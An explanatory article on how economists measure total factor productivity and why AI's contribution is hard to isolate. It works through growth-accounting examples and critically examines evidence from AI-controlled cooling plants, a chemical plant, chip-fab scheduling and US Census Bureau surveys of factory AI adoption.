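# AI and total factor productivity: the evidence and the problems of measuring it

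## What total factor productivity measures and where AI enters it

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all measured inputs combined: the hours people work, the machines and software they use, and the energy, materials and services a producer buys. It rises when a factory, an industry or a country makes more from the same inputs, or the same amount from fewer. Some statistical offices call it multifactor productivity. The OECD manual *Measuring Productivity* (2001) traces the theory to Jan Tinbergen in 1942 and, independently, to Robert Solow in 1957. Economists have since used TFP growth as their closest available measure of technical progress.

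Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attractive measure for studying artificial intelligence (AI) because a firm that adopts AI usually also spends on subscriptions, computers and training. A rise in what its staff produce per hour may therefore mean only that the firm has bought more of these other things. TFP growth is what remains after an economist has accounted for those purchases. Much of the difficulty with AI arises because economists may not be able to find them all.

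### Productivity with one input at a time

Output here means a quantity, such as tonnes of steel or numbers of cars. Most producers make too many different things to count in one unit. For most manufacturing industries, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) therefore takes sales, adjusts them for changes in inventories, and divides by a price index to remove the effect of price changes. It uses physical quantities in only some industries, according to its *Technical Note* (2025).

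A single-factor productivity measure divides output by one input. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, material productivity is output per unit of materials, and energy productivity is output per unit of energy. These ratios are simple to compute but easy to misread. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010), a survey of research on why producers differ, points out that two producers with identical technology can have quite different labour productivity if one uses more capital. Higher labour productivity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a producer's workers are more skilled.

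Engineers often measure process speed instead, either as throughput (how much a process completes per hour) or as lead time (how long one item takes to pass through it). The OECD manual gives cars per day as a typical example. Such figures are useful for comparing factories, but they are hard to add up across different products. They also cover only the process being measured. If an AI controller speeds up a paint line by 10% but the assembly line after it stays as slow as before, the factory ships no more cars. A shorter lead time can still raise TFP by reducing the stock of half-finished goods. BLS counts inventories as capital, so the factory then needs less capital for the same output.

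### The formula, and one factory

To combine the inputs, economists weight each one's growth by its share of total cost. The method is called growth accounting:

**TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth in hours + capital share × growth in capital + energy share × growth in energy + materials share × growth in materials + services share × growth in services)**

The method is usually called KLEMS, from the initials of capital (K), labour, energy, materials and services. It weights each input by its share of costs because, under some assumptions, that share approximates how much output responds to the input. If labour is a quarter of costs, 1% more labour should yield about 0.25% more output. The assumptions listed in the OECD manual are that producers minimise costs or maximise revenue, and that they compete in markets where none of them can set prices. Syverson adds constant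 returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. No industry meets all these assumptions exactly.

Take an invented factory whose output grows 4% in a year. It cuts working hours and energy use, and buys more of everything else.

| Input | Share of cost | Growth in the year | Contribution to input growth (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour (hours) | 0.25 | −2% | −0.50 |
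| Capital | 0.15 | +3% | +0.45 |
| Materials | 0.45 | +2% | +0.90 |
| Energy | 0.05 | −5% | −0.25 |
| Services | 0.10 | +8% | +0.80 |
| All inputs | 1.00 | | +1.40 |

Combined inputs grow 1.4%, so TFP grows 4 − 1.4 = 2.6%. Among the single-factor measures, labour productivity rises about 6%, since output is up 4% and hours are down 2%. Energy productivity rises about 9%, and material productivity about 2%.

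These figures are consistent because TFP growth is the average of the growth in each input's productivity, weighted by that input's share of costs. A large gain for one input can therefore add little to TFP. The 9% gain in energy productivity adds 0.45 percentage points, because energy is a twentieth of costs, while the 2% gain in material productivity adds 0.9 points. If AI cuts a plant's energy bill, the effect on TFP depends on how much of the plant's costs went to energy.

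BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) splits a rise in labour productivity into TFP growth, the contributions of capital, energy, materials and services per hour, and a term for changes in the composition of the workforce. In the factory, TFP growth, the gain in overall efficiency, accounts for 2.6 points of the 6% rise, which is less than half. More materials per hour account for 1.8 points, more services per hour for 1.0 and more capital per hour (capital deepening) for 0.75, while lower energy use per hour subtracts 0.15.

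Now suppose that all the growth in services comes from an AI subscription. The subscription makes up a fifth of the services bill, or 2% of total cost, and the factory's use of it grows 40% while its use of other services stays flat. This growth contributes the 0.8 points in the table. If the statistician leaves it out, inputs appear to grow by only 0.6% and TFP by 3.4%. The factory's TFP growth then looks almost a third higher, though nothing in the factory has changed, because the subscription's contribution is counted as a gain in efficiency.

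### Gross output and value added

The factory's 2.6% is TFP measured on gross output, which is everything the factory makes. Many published figures instead use value added, which is gross output minus intermediate inputs (the energy, materials and services the producer buys and uses up). Labour and capital are then the only inputs left.

The OECD manual shows that value-added TFP growth equals gross-output TFP growth divided by the share of value added in gross output. In the factory, labour and capital make up 40% of costs, so gross-output TFP growth of 2.6% corresponds to value-added TFP growth of 6.5%. The mistake over the AI subscription raises these figures to 3.4% and 8.5%, an error of 0.8 percentage points in the gross-output measure and 2 points in the value-added measure.

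In the manual's data for Finland's machinery and equipment industry, TFP grew 2.7% a year between 1990 and 1998 when measured on gross output and 7.8% when measured on value added. Both figures are valid. Gross-output TFP comes closer to measuring technical change inside the industry, while value-added TFP indicates how far the industry can turn that change into income for the economy. If one study of a technology reported 7.8% and a study of another reported 2.7%, the gap could come from the definitions and would not by itself show that the first technology worked three times as well.

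The ratio between value-added and gross-output TFP growth can also change over time. In the Finnish industry, value added fell from 38.9% of output in the first half of the period to 33.4% in the second. Between the two halves, gross-output TFP growth rose by 1.2 percentage points and value-added TFP growth by 4.1. The same could happen wherever firms replace their own staff with AI services they buy, because value added becomes a smaller share of output and any given efficiency gain then looks larger when measured on value added.

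Labour productivity has the opposite weakness. The manual gives the example of an industry that replaces some of its own labour with purchases from another industry. Hours fall from 10 to 7 while gross output hardly changes, so gross output per hour rises by about 41%. Value added per hour rises by 8%, and gross-output TFP by only 3.3%. A firm that replaces some of its customer-service staff with a chatbot subscription is outsourcing in the same way, so sales per employee is a very poor measure of its productivity.

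The United States measures TFP differently for industries and for the economy as a whole. For industries, BLS uses sectoral output, which is gross output minus sales between establishments in the same industry, and counts all five kinds of input. For the whole private business sector, BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) uses value added and counts only capital and labour. Industry figures also do not average out to the national one. In the OECD's illustration, a 1% gain in every industry may add up to 1.5% for the economy, because industries sell to one another and pass on their gains. Results for a factory and for a country therefore need converting before they can be compared.

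### How AI gets into the accounts

National accounts have no line for AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026) state this for the United States in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Both work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts. The accounts record AI under other categories, depending on how a firm obtains it.

AI that a firm owns counts as capital. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a telecommunications company that pays a software firm $100 for an AI customer-service application. BEA records the $100 as investment in software. If the company builds the application itself, BEA also records investment, which in the example is $50 of research and development and $50 of software. The software then joins the capital stock,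 and productivity statisticians count its use each year as an input, valued at an estimated rental price that covers depreciation and a return on the money invested.

Estimates of the value of AI built in-house are less reliable than those for purchased AI. *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* (Strassner, 2024), an International Monetary Fund presentation, describes the updated international standard, under which statisticians value purchased AI at its market price and AI built in-house at what it cost to build. The OECD manual warns that when statisticians infer output from inputs in this way, measured productivity growth is either zero by construction or reflects their own assumptions. A firm that learns to build the same model with half the staff would, on a cost basis, appear to have built half as much AI. The new standard does list AI as an "of which" item under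 computer software, so countries can separate it from other programs where that is useful.

**As a service that a firm buys.** Firms use much of today's AI without owning it. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, describe two usual contracts. Firms that connect their own software to a model typically pay per million tokens (a token is roughly a word), and firms that give their staff a chatbot pay a monthly or annual fee per seat. Highfill and colleagues imagine a software firm that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and then sells a program for $100. The $25 is an intermediate input, so the firm's value added is $75 and the AI provider's is $25. If the firm had instead bought a licence that lasted for years, the $25 would have counted as investment and the firm's value added would have been $100, even if the code generator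 and the program were identical.

Whether a firm rents or owns its AI matters less for gross-output TFP than for value-added TFP. If the invented factory owned its AI instead of subscribing, at the same yearly cost and with the same growth in use, the 0.8 points would move from services to capital and gross-output TFP growth would stay at 2.6%. But value-added TFP growth would fall from 6.5% to about 6.2%, because capital is part of value added and bought services are not. A study that uses value added can therefore find small TFP differences between firms that come from their contracts for AI.

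Finding the subscriptions in the data is the larger problem. Carpinelli and colleagues note that statisticians often see only a broad technology category, because AI is included in software, cloud services and equipment, and the big cloud companies do not formally report their AI revenue separately. Highfill and Samuels add that firms may get AI free or bundled with something else. If an office suite adds an AI assistant at no extra charge, its users gain a new input, but their extra output looks like TFP growth unless the price index for office software reflects the improvement.

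**As unrecorded capital.** Firms also build lasting assets around AI that have no physical form, such as data, trained staff and reorganised work, which economists call intangible capital. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND primer, compares two firms that each spend $100 million. One builds a factory, and the accounts show $100 million of investment. The other develops an AI model, redesigns its processes around it and retrains its workforce, and much of that spending counts as an operating cost. The example slightly overstates the difference for the United States, where BEA treats in-house software and research as investment, but it holds well for the redesign and retraining. While a firm does that work, the accounts include its wage bill and hours but not the asset they produce, which can lower measured TFP at first and raise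 it later, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve.

Data are one example of such an asset. The 2025 revision of the international standard recommends treating the data that organisations collect for their own use as capital. BEA researchers applied this to American figures for 2002 to 2024, and BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* (2026) summarises the results. Economic growth was about 0.07 percentage points a year faster, because output now included the data that firms produced. Aggregate TFP growth was slightly lower, because the growth in capital more than offset the extra output. Part of the TFP growth measured earlier had therefore come from the use of uncounted data. The effect on TFP, which came entirely from the change in accounting, was small for the economy as a whole and varied by industry; some service industries gained TFP.

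As part of the unexplained remainder, AI can raise its user's TFP even when every dollar spent on it appears in the accounts. The formula weights AI by its share of cost, so if the factory's subscription adds more output than that weight implies, the excess is counted as TFP. So are gains from better scheduling, fewer faults or an idea that a manager gets from a chatbot, none of which is billed separately. Most people have this effect in mind when they ask whether AI makes an economy more productive. Highfill and colleagues point out that the accounts do not show it separately. In their example, the software firm's gains from the code generator are included in its operating surplus, along with everything else that affects profit.

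Better figures on the supply of AI may come. BEA's director, Arora (2026), announced in June that the bureau would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy during the year. These will cover the production of AI, including data centres and algorithm development, but will not by themselves show what AI does for the firms that use it.

### What else is in the remainder

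Syverson calls TFP "at its heart, a residual", and in some ways a measure of ignorance. Nobody observes it directly. It includes anything that raises output without raising a recorded input, as well as every error in recording outputs or inputs.

Economies of scale can raise measured TFP. Suppose a plant doubles all its inputs and gets 2.2 times the output, because one control room can serve two production lines. The formula assumes that doubling inputs doubles output, so the extra 10% appears as TFP growth. Putting idle capacity back to use also raises measured TFP. BLS assumes that capital services move in proportion to the capital stock, so an idle machine counts as much as one that runs all day. When orders recover and the machine restarts, output rises but measured capital does not, so TFP jumps. If the plant installs AI in the same year, the jump will look like an effect of AI.

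Some TFP statistics also include the effect of workers' skills. In its figures for detailed industries, BLS adds up hours without regard to who works them, so the extra output of more experienced technicians counts as TFP. Its broader figures adjust hours for age, education and sex, so the same technicians would raise labour input instead.

TFP can also rise through reallocation, the movement of work between producers. Suppose one plant makes 200 units from each bundle of inputs and another makes 100. With 50 bundles each, they make 15,000 units. If 10 bundles move to the better plant, they make 16,000. Their combined TFP has risen by almost 7%, although neither plant has improved. Syverson found a similar gap within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, where a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile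 from the same measured inputs. AI could therefore raise an industry's TFP by helping more productive firms expand, and a study that follows individual firms would miss that gain.

TFP can also leave out progress that AI brought. If a machine maker adds AI vision to its inspection equipment and charges more for it, and the price index adjusts for the better quality, the buyer's measured capital input rises. The OECD manual calls this embodied technical change, and growth accounting assigns it to capital. The manual also notes that new technology raises incomes, which leads to more investment, and growth accounting credits the resulting output to capital as well. AI could therefore raise output per hour considerably while barely changing TFP growth in the firms that use it.

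### Sales, quantities and the firms that choose AI

The discussion so far assumes that output is measured as a quantity, which gives physical productivity. Data on individual firms rarely include quantities, so researchers generally divide each firm's sales by a price index for its whole industry. This gives revenue productivity, which changes with the firm's own prices.

Suppose two factories each make 1,000 pumps from the same inputs. The first sells them at $100 and the second, which has no competitor nearby, sells them at $110. Revenue productivity is 10% higher at the second factory, but physical productivity is the same at both. Now the first factory installs AI process control, makes 1,100 pumps from the same inputs, and cuts its price to $95 to sell them all. Its sales rise from $100,000 to $104,500. The second factory buys AI pricing software, raises its price to $115.50 and still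 sells 1,000 pumps, so its sales rise from $110,000 to $115,500. If the industry price index is unchanged, revenue productivity rises 4.5% at the first factory and 5% at the second, while physical productivity rises 10% at the first and stays the same at the second. A researcher with only sales data would rank the pricing software above the process control.

Real data support the pattern in the example. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), studied industries where they could see each producer's prices and quantities separately. Producers with higher physical productivity tended to charge lower prices, while those with higher revenue productivity tended to charge higher ones. Efficient producers tend to pass some of their advantage on to customers, so sales figures understate it. Revenue's one advantage is that it captures product improvements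 reflected in higher prices, which a count of pumps misses. Syverson accepts revenue as a measure when price differences reflect quality, but objects when they reflect market power.

A last difficulty is selection. Firms that were already better, or different, tend to be the ones that adopt AI, so if we compare users with non-users, the measured effect of AI includes an advantage the users already had. Such advantages last. In the studies Syverson surveys, a producer 10% above the average in one year is typically still 6% to 8% above it in the next.

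## Energy, material and time savings when AI runs a process

Selection is less of a problem within a single process than between firms, because engineers can switch an AI controller on and off and compare the same equipment with itself. A saving is the energy, material or time the process would have used without the AI, minus what it did use. Meters measure only the second amount, so engineers still have to estimate the first, called the baseline. A poor estimate can show a saving where there was none.

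### Cooling plants that alternated between AI and ordinary control

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a test that comes close to an ideal comparison. The researchers, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane Technologies, used AI to control two chiller plants, which make the cold water for air conditioning. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. Every five minutes it read 50 sensor values and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run. The goal was to use as little energy as possible while staying within the building managers' comfort limits.

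The researchers compared the AI with Trane's rule-based controller. The two ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site, so both faced similar weather and demand. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every switch to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a 2026 review, attributes the 9% to the campus and the 13% to the mixed-use building, and describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad rollout.

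Alternating also separated the AI's effect from that of better management. Engineers had tuned Trane's rules while preparing the plants for AI. Because the tuned rules kept running every other day, both sides of the comparison benefited from the tuning. A before-and-after comparison would have credited those savings to the AI. Luo and colleagues expect AI to save more at an average plant that nobody has tuned. That seems right, though such a plant could get part of the saving without the AI by tuning its rules.

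I would be less confident about the exact percentages.

The tests ran between summer and winter, and the AI saved more in cool weather and at low load, when spare equipment gave it more options. Savings would probably be smaller over a full summer. Luo and colleagues also weight each group of hours by the time spent in it, and if they averaged percentage savings this way, their figures overstate the energy saved. Suppose a plant draws 100 kW for 50 hours, when AI saves 20%, and 300 kW for another 50 hours, when it saves 4%. The time-weighted average is 12%, but total energy use falls from 20,000 kWh to 18,400, or 8%. Luo and colleagues report both of their figures without a confidence interval.

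*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, a 2025 field test of home heating, puts the saving from reinforcement learning at 20.9%, with a 95% interval from 2.6% to 38.4%, so the true saving could be negligible or more than a third. The test also included model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the building. It saved 18.1%, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.80). Both did better than a home with no supervisory controller, so the test supports planning ahead but can't show that learning added anything.

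The savings claimed for data centres are larger. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% from reinforcement learning in a working data centre. It also cites Google's 2016 figure of a 40% cut in cooling energy, and later criticism that the claim was not peer reviewed and that others could not reproduce it.

### How a baseline can create a saving

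Many plants cannot switch controllers every day, for instance because they take too long to settle after a change. Engineers then model how the plant behaved under ordinary control and use the model to estimate what the plant would have consumed under that control in the new conditions.

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built such a model for a hotel. It learns only from days when the ordinary controls ran the building. One of its main variables is the number of degrees by which the day's mean temperature exceeds 20.25°C, the point above which cooling demand starts to climb. In simplified form:

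**Expected energy = a + b × (degrees above 20.25°C, or zero on cooler days)**

With ordinary controls, a hypothetical hotel uses 1,000 kWh a day, plus 100 kWh for each degree that the average outdoor temperature is above 20.25°C. Last July averaged 28.25°C, so it used 1,800 kWh a day. This July it installs AI, the average is 26.25°C, and it uses 1,550 kWh a day. That is 14% less than last July, but the ordinary controls would have used only 1,600 kWh at this July's temperature. The AI therefore saved 50 kWh a day, or 3%, and the other 200 kWh of the reduction came from cooler weather. A factory needs the same kind of correction for output and product mix, since a furnace usually needs less energy per tonne when it is full than when it is half empty.

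The baseline model's predicted total came within 0.07% of the metered energy over 46 days that were not used to fit it. But Ali and colleagues would accept a baseline with a bias of up to 5%, which would be half of a 10% saving. They therefore plan to certify a saving only if its uncertainty interval excludes zero. So far their AI has only logged recommendations for 104 cooling units, which the existing controls still run, and they claim no saving.

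Even with an accurate model, savings can be overestimated if the meter covers too little of the building. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulates five cold days in a building where an advanced controller ran one quarter of the floor area. The controller let that quarter get cooler, so heat flowed in from the rest of the building.

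| Part of the building | Heating cost, ordinary control | Heating cost, advanced control | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled quarter | $10.17 | $8.34 | −18% |
| Everything else | $30.49 | $31.70 | +4% |
| Whole building | $40.66 | $40.04 | −1.5% |

A researcher who metered only the controlled quarter would report a saving of $1.83, about three times the true $0.62. Khabbazi and Kircher show that for a room with no outside wall, none of the apparent saving is real. This mistake is common. Of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings, 46 covered tests that controlled only part of a building, and none of these explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring rooms. Luo and colleagues avoided a similar error by measuring the whole chiller plant. Their AI sometimes ran the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work more efficiently, so metering the chillers alone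 would have overstated the saving.

Simulations can also overstate how well AI performs when they use simplified assumptions about occupancy or load, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026).

### Steam and yield at a Japanese chemical plant

AI has run part of a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for more than four years. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, using both waste heat and steam. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while capturing as much waste heat as possible. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the AI's vendor, Yokogawa, describes the change. Engineers trained the AI on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations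 and typed in the ones they accepted. In January and February 2022, the AI then ran the process alone for 35 days, and all the product met its specification. After a maintenance shutdown it continued for about a year, and the plant adopted it permanently.

Yokogawa (2023), the vendor, reports that the AI cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so readers can infer little from it about the plant's total energy use. Yokogawa gives no tonnage, no dates for the manual period and no margin of error. It does not say whether it adjusted for the weather or the composition of the feed, although outdoor temperatures at the site vary by about 40°C over the year and the feed changes daily. Engineers also modified the plant during the shutdown, so the comparison may include the effect of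 that work.

The evidence that AI produced the saving is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional controls, and that the AI moves both valves at once, which a human operator cannot do. ENEOS has also kept the system for years, which it would be unlikely to do if the saving had vanished after the trial.

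The evidence for material savings is weaker. Yokogawa claims "high yield" and an end to off-specification product, but gives no figure for yield. Material savings could matter more than the steam savings. In the invented factory of the previous section, materials made up 45% of costs and energy 5%, so a 1% cut in materials would be worth almost as much as a 10% cut in energy.

### Little's law and the bottleneck

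For process speed, the useful check is Little's law, which connects three quantities:

**Work in progress = throughput × lead time**

Suppose a chip plant finishes 100 lots of wafers a day and has 4,000 lots in process. The average lot then takes 40 days to pass through. If the plant cuts this lead time to 36 days at the same throughput, it needs only 3,600 lots in process. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds for averages over a period in which the number of lots in process is roughly stable.

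Now suppose that photolithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on the wafers, can handle only 100 lots a day, while cleaning can handle 120. If AI speeds up cleaning by 10%, to 132 lots a day, the plant still finishes only 100, because photolithography is the bottleneck. If managers respond to the faster cleaning by starting 105 lots a day, the queue for photolithography grows by five lots a day. After 60 days the plant holds 4,300 lots, and a new one takes 43 days to get through. Output hasn't changed, but the plant has more money tied up in stock. Work in progress also rose at AI-using plants in the US Census Bureau's surveys.

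Speeding up photolithography by 10%, by contrast, lets the plant finish 110 lots a day, provided it has the orders and the other steps can keep up. With 4,000 lots in process, lead time falls to about 36 days.

### Scheduling in chip plants

Bottlenecks in chip plants move because each lot goes through hundreds of steps and returns to the same machines many times. Better scheduling can therefore raise output without any machine running faster. At Seagate's plant in Springtown, Northern Ireland, which makes recording heads for hard disks, software from Flexciton issues a new schedule every five minutes. Moss, Xenos and O'Donnell (2022), in *Deployment of an Advanced A.I. Scheduler at Photolithography*, report that one group of photolithography machines processed 9.4% more after the plant adopted the software, while queue time fell 4.3%. Moss and Xenos work for Flexciton, and O'Donnell for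 Seagate.

They compared several months before the change with several months after it, and don't mention adjusting for product mix or the amount of work arriving. They give results for only one of the plant's four types of photolithography toolset. But photolithography is usually the bottleneck, so a gain there could raise the whole plant's throughput. Semiconductor Engineering's *Using ML For Improved Fab Scheduling* says a later conference presentation put the rise in plant-wide throughput at 8.7%. Flexciton (2025) advertises 6–8% for its scheduling software. None of these figures comes with a margin of error.

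The estimated time saving from scheduling software at the same plant depends heavily on the baseline. *Fab-Wide Scheduling of Semiconductor Plants* (Konstantelos, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) used snapshots of the plant taken over 14 days to compute how long the same wafers would take under different scheduling methods. Flexciton's plant-wide scheduler cut lead time by 9.79% compared with a rule that serves whichever wafers have waited longest, but by only 1.15% compared with a set of good priority rules. Konstantelos and colleagues expect the true benefit to exceed 1.15%, because each snapshot covered only the next 12 hours and missed gains that build up over time.

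Those averages also give more weight to urgent wafers. Compared with serving the longest-waiting wafers first, lead time fell 21% for the highest-priority wafers and rose 18% for the lowest. A plant may well want that trade-off. But by Little's law, reordering the queue shortens the unweighted average lead time only if throughput rises or work in progress falls, so the weighted average can improve without any increase in output.

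Konstantelos and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a well-defined counterfactual for the live plant. To get closer to one, they propose simulating the old dispatch rules using the actual record of machine breakdowns and availability, then comparing the simulated output with what the plant achieved. The simulation would account for operating conditions in a factory, much as the weather-adjusted model accounts for weather in a hotel.

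Whether Seagate's gain counts as an AI gain depends partly on how AI is defined. Flexciton calls its product an "A.I. scheduler", but the papers describe mathematical programming, rules of thumb and simulation, and give no central role to a model that learns from data. In *About AI-Based Real-Time Dispatching as Compared to Optimized Scheduling in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Lendermann (2024) treats optimised scheduling as an alternative to reinforcement learning. He objects that reinforcement learning has been shown to improve only on rule-based dispatching, and he expects optimised scheduling to outperform both.

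*Supporting Fab Operations Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sood, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) describes reinforcement learning software that Micron has used in production to adjust the weights in its dispatch rules, so that more wafers pass through bottleneck machines. The paper plots each shift's gain over the weights that engineers had set by hand. Where the software would have brought no gain or a loss, it plots zero, because the plant goes back to the engineers' settings. That is fair if the engineers know about the loss before the shift starts, but it overstates the gain if they learn of it only afterwards. For example, four shifts with effects of +4%, −3%, +2% and −3% average zero, but with the losses set to zero they average +1.5%.

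Plant-wide control by reinforcement learning is at an earlier stage. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) found consistent gains in throughput, but only in simulations of industrial scenarios.

A plant may also give up speed to save energy or materials. At a Renesas chip plant in Florida, Flexciton's scheduling software delayed batches so that cleaning tools and furnaces could be filled more completely. *Deploying an Advanced A.I. Diffusion Scheduler at a Renesas Fab* (Adamson, Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) compared September 2022 with June 2023, two months with similar amounts of work in progress. Average batches grew 36% at the cleaning tools and 13% at the furnaces. The cleaning tools handled 6% more work in 20% fewer batches, which should save energy and chemicals, although the paper measures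 neither. The system did what Renesas had asked for, but lead time at these tools rose slightly, so it would look like a failure if judged by speed alone.

Outside chipmaking, *Lenovo Schedules Laptop Manufacturing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that a laptop factory's order backlog fell by 20% and its planning time fell from six hours to 30 minutes. It also credits the system with $2.69 billion of extra revenue in 2020. Demand for computers was growing at the time, and a Gartner report cited in the paper says worldwide PC shipments rose 10.7% in the last quarter of that year. The planning time directly measures process speed, but the revenue figure depends on how much the factory would have sold without the system.

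### From an input saving to TFP

To turn such a saving into TFP, take a factory that makes the same output with 10% less energy, where energy is 5% of its costs:

**TFP gain = 10% × 0.05 = 0.5%**

If the factory's costs are $100 million a year, it saves $500,000 of energy, but it also has to pay for the AI. If sensors, software and engineers' time cost $200,000 a year, they add 0.2% to its inputs, and the TFP gain falls to 0.3%. If they cost $500,000 a year, the TFP gain disappears, even though energy productivity has still risen 11%. A subsidy can hide part of that cost, and Japan's industry ministry subsidised the project that included the Yokkaichi trial.

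The gain also occurs only once. TFP growth is 0.3% in the year the system starts working, then returns to its earlier rate unless the AI keeps finding new savings.

Few AI systems control all of a factory's energy use. Suppose a factory has annual costs of $100 million, energy is 5% of those costs, and chillers account for a fifth of its energy use. If it installs AI like the system on the university campus, which cut a chiller plant's energy use by 9%, its total energy use falls by 1.8% and its TFP rises by 0.09% before the cost of the AI. The AI would have to cost less than $90,000 a year to raise TFP at all. In a plant where energy is 30% of costs, a 10% cut in all energy use would raise TFP by 3%.

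Higher throughput at a bottleneck can be worth much more, because it spreads the cost of machines and staff over more output. Suppose materials and energy make up 40% of a chip plant's costs and grow in line with output, while other inputs stay fixed. An 8.7% rise in throughput would then raise TFP by 8.7 − 0.4 × 8.7 = 5.2%, before counting the cost of the software. If the plant can't sell the extra chips, it gains only spare capacity, and its TFP doesn't rise until it cuts hours or sells machines.

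The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that AI could save more than 13 exajoules a year across all sectors by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption, if firms overcome the barriers to wider use. An estimate published in RiEnergia puts the potential saving in industry alone above Mexico's present energy consumption. Both figures are projections, not measurements. The IEA also expects that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which is about as large as the potential saving across all sectors.

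The IEA estimates that AI could reduce energy costs in energy-intensive industries by "3-10 percentage points". The equivalent TFP gain depends on what those points measure. If they are percentage points of total cost, the gain is 3–10%. If they mean 3–10% off the energy bill, a plant that spends 30% of its costs on energy would gain 0.9–3%. Both ranges are before subtracting the cost of the AI.

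## American factories in the Census Bureau's surveys

A factory can save steam with an AI controller and still become less productive as a whole if installing the AI disrupts the rest of its work. To detect this, researchers need records of everything the plant buys and makes, not just a meter on one process. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) linked such records to two US Census Bureau surveys. They found that factories that used more AI had lower TFP at first, by 1.33% to 44% depending on the method. Firms that adopted early and survived then grew faster. The researchers call this pattern a productivity J-curve, and they attribute the dip mainly to the real costs of reorganising a factory rather than to assets missing from the accounts.

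The smaller estimates look credible. The 44% estimate does not apply to a typical factory, and it may be wrong even for the unusual factories it is meant to describe.

### How the survey measured AI

The main source is the Bureau's 2021 Management and Organizational Practices Survey, which plants were legally required to answer. About two-thirds did, and McElheran and colleagues use the responses of roughly 28,500 of them. The average plant in their data had about 170 employees and was 29 years old. McElheran and her co-author Erik Brynjolfsson helped design the questions. Interviewers first tried the questions on 36 respondents, according to the Bureau's application for permission to run the survey (U.S. Census Bureau, *2021 Management and Organizational Practices Survey*, 2021).

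The survey defined AI as a computer system that learns from its surroundings and uses what it has learned to make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward a goal that people have set. The researchers added the condition that people set the goal because test respondents resisted the idea of machines choosing their own goals.

The survey asked about AI in two ways because managers often know it either by the business function it serves or by the name of the technology. One block of questions covered six functions: production scheduling, quality control, safety and environmental compliance, maintenance, logistics and sales forecasting. A manager who had bought maintenance software that relies on AI would recognise it there. The other block listed technologies, such as machine vision, speech recognition and AI-enabled robots, which a manager whose engineers train their own models would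 know by name. In 2021, 22.8% of plants used some AI on the broad measure, which counts a yes in either block, and 12.6% did on the narrow measure, which counts only the technologies. Plants used AI for about 8% of production on the broad measure and 2.3% on the narrow one.

A separate question covered predictive analytics, meaning statistical models that forecast from past data without learning by themselves, which almost 65% of plants used. A survey that let managers decide whether such models count as AI could have reported a rate of AI use nearly three times as high.

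AI hidden in machinery causes the opposite error. A manager may not know that the plant's inspection camera runs a neural network. McElheran and colleagues think this was rare, since most managers recognised predictive analytics and would probably recognise AI too. That is only partly reassuring, because a manager sees a sales forecast every month but may never look inside a camera. They also argue that hidden AI would make users and supposed non-users look more alike, and so hide any effect. This holds if hidden AI is spread evenly, but if the most productive plants have the most of it, they raise the average productivity of the supposed non-users and make reported AI look worse than it is.

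The survey also left out most small factories. According to the Census Bureau's *Methodology*, the estimates do not represent about 187,000 small and medium-sized companies with a single plant. In its application, the Bureau put these at 64% of the manufacturing plants from which it draws its samples. McElheran and colleagues nonetheless describe their weighted figures as representative of all of the roughly 300,000 American plants. Larger plants use more AI, so the true share for all factories was probably below 23%.

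Newer figures show how much the question's wording affects reported AI use. Until November 2025, the Bureau's regular survey of firms in all industries covered AI used "in producing goods or services". The Bureau now asks about AI "in any business function", and 19.8% of firms reported using it in the period ending in early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026) reports that the rate under the new question was double the rate under the old one a few months earlier.

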